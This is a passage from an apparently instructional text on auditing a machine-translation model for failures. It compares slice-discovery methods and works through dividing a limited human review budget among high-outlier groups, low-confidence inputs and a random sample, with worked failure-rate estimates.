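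| All test inputs | Spotlight, InfEmbed, the chest X-ray method | Last-layer embeddings for the Spotlight; training data and model parameters for InfEmbed; a suitable embedding for the X-ray method |
| All test inputs, plus concepts | CB-SLICE | A network that predicts through concepts |

Reviewers' judgements can also serve as labels for the error-based methods, but a small review limits what those methods can find. If reviewers have read 500 sentences and 10% are failures, there are only 50 failures to group. A Spotlight region with 2% of the data would contain about ten sentences, some of them correct. With so few, reading all 50 failures and sorting them by hand is more sensible.

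If a test set is fully labelled, an auditor can find the model's errors on it by comparing predictions with labels, without an outlier score. The score may still help to explain why the model does poorly on a particular group of inputs. If the group's mean score is high, collecting similar training data is a reasonable first fix to try. If the mean score is low, the auditor should first check the training labels and look for a cue that misleads the model.

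### Dividing the review budget

An auditor who starts without labels can divide the review among groups with high outlier scores, low-confidence inputs and a random sample of the whole test set. Each part can reveal failures that the others are likely to miss.

| Part of the review | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| High-outlier groups | Failures on subjects that the training data barely cover | Failures on familiar subjects |
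| Low-confidence inputs | Failures where classes overlap or the model is undecided | Confident errors |
| Random sample | Any kind of failure, including confident errors on familiar inputs, and the overall failure rate | Small groups |

Suppose the auditor of the translation system can have 700 sentences reviewed from a test set of 10,000. The high-outlier groups contain 500 sentences, and another 1,000 have low confidence. Reviewers read 200 sentences chosen at random from each of these two lists and 200 chosen at random from the whole test set, which leaves 100 reviews in reserve. About 170 of the 200 sentences from the whole test set will be on neither list.

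If reviewers find 40 failures in the high-outlier sample, the rate is 20%, which suggests about 100 failures in those groups. Fifty failures in the low-confidence sample suggest about 250 among the 1,000. If seven of the 170 sentences sampled from the remaining 8,500 are failures, the rate is only about 4%, but it suggests another 350 failures. Half of the estimated 700 failures are then outside both lists, even though both lists have a much higher failure rate. The estimate of 350 is rough, with an approximate 95% interval of 170 to 700.

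A random sample of 200 sentences can easily miss the failures in a small group. If the model fails on half the sentences in a group that makes up 1% of the test set, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of those failures. The auditor would need about 600 sentences for a 95% chance of including at least one.

The auditor can use the 100 reviews in reserve when the random sample contains a confident failure on a familiar subject. A reviewer who finds "once a day" mistranslated can search the test set for the phrase and check other sentences that contain it. For a less obvious error, the auditor can review the failed input's nearest neighbours in one or two embeddings, or use the adaptive search to divide the remaining reviews among several suspected groups. These follow-up reviews should not count towards the estimated failure rates, because the auditor chose them after seeing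 an error.

Equal samples are a reasonable start when nothing is known about the model. In later audits, the auditor can review more sentences from whichever list has produced more unexpected failures, but should keep a random sample each time. Without it, reviewers could miss a new kind of confident error on familiar inputs, however many sentences they read from the other two lists.
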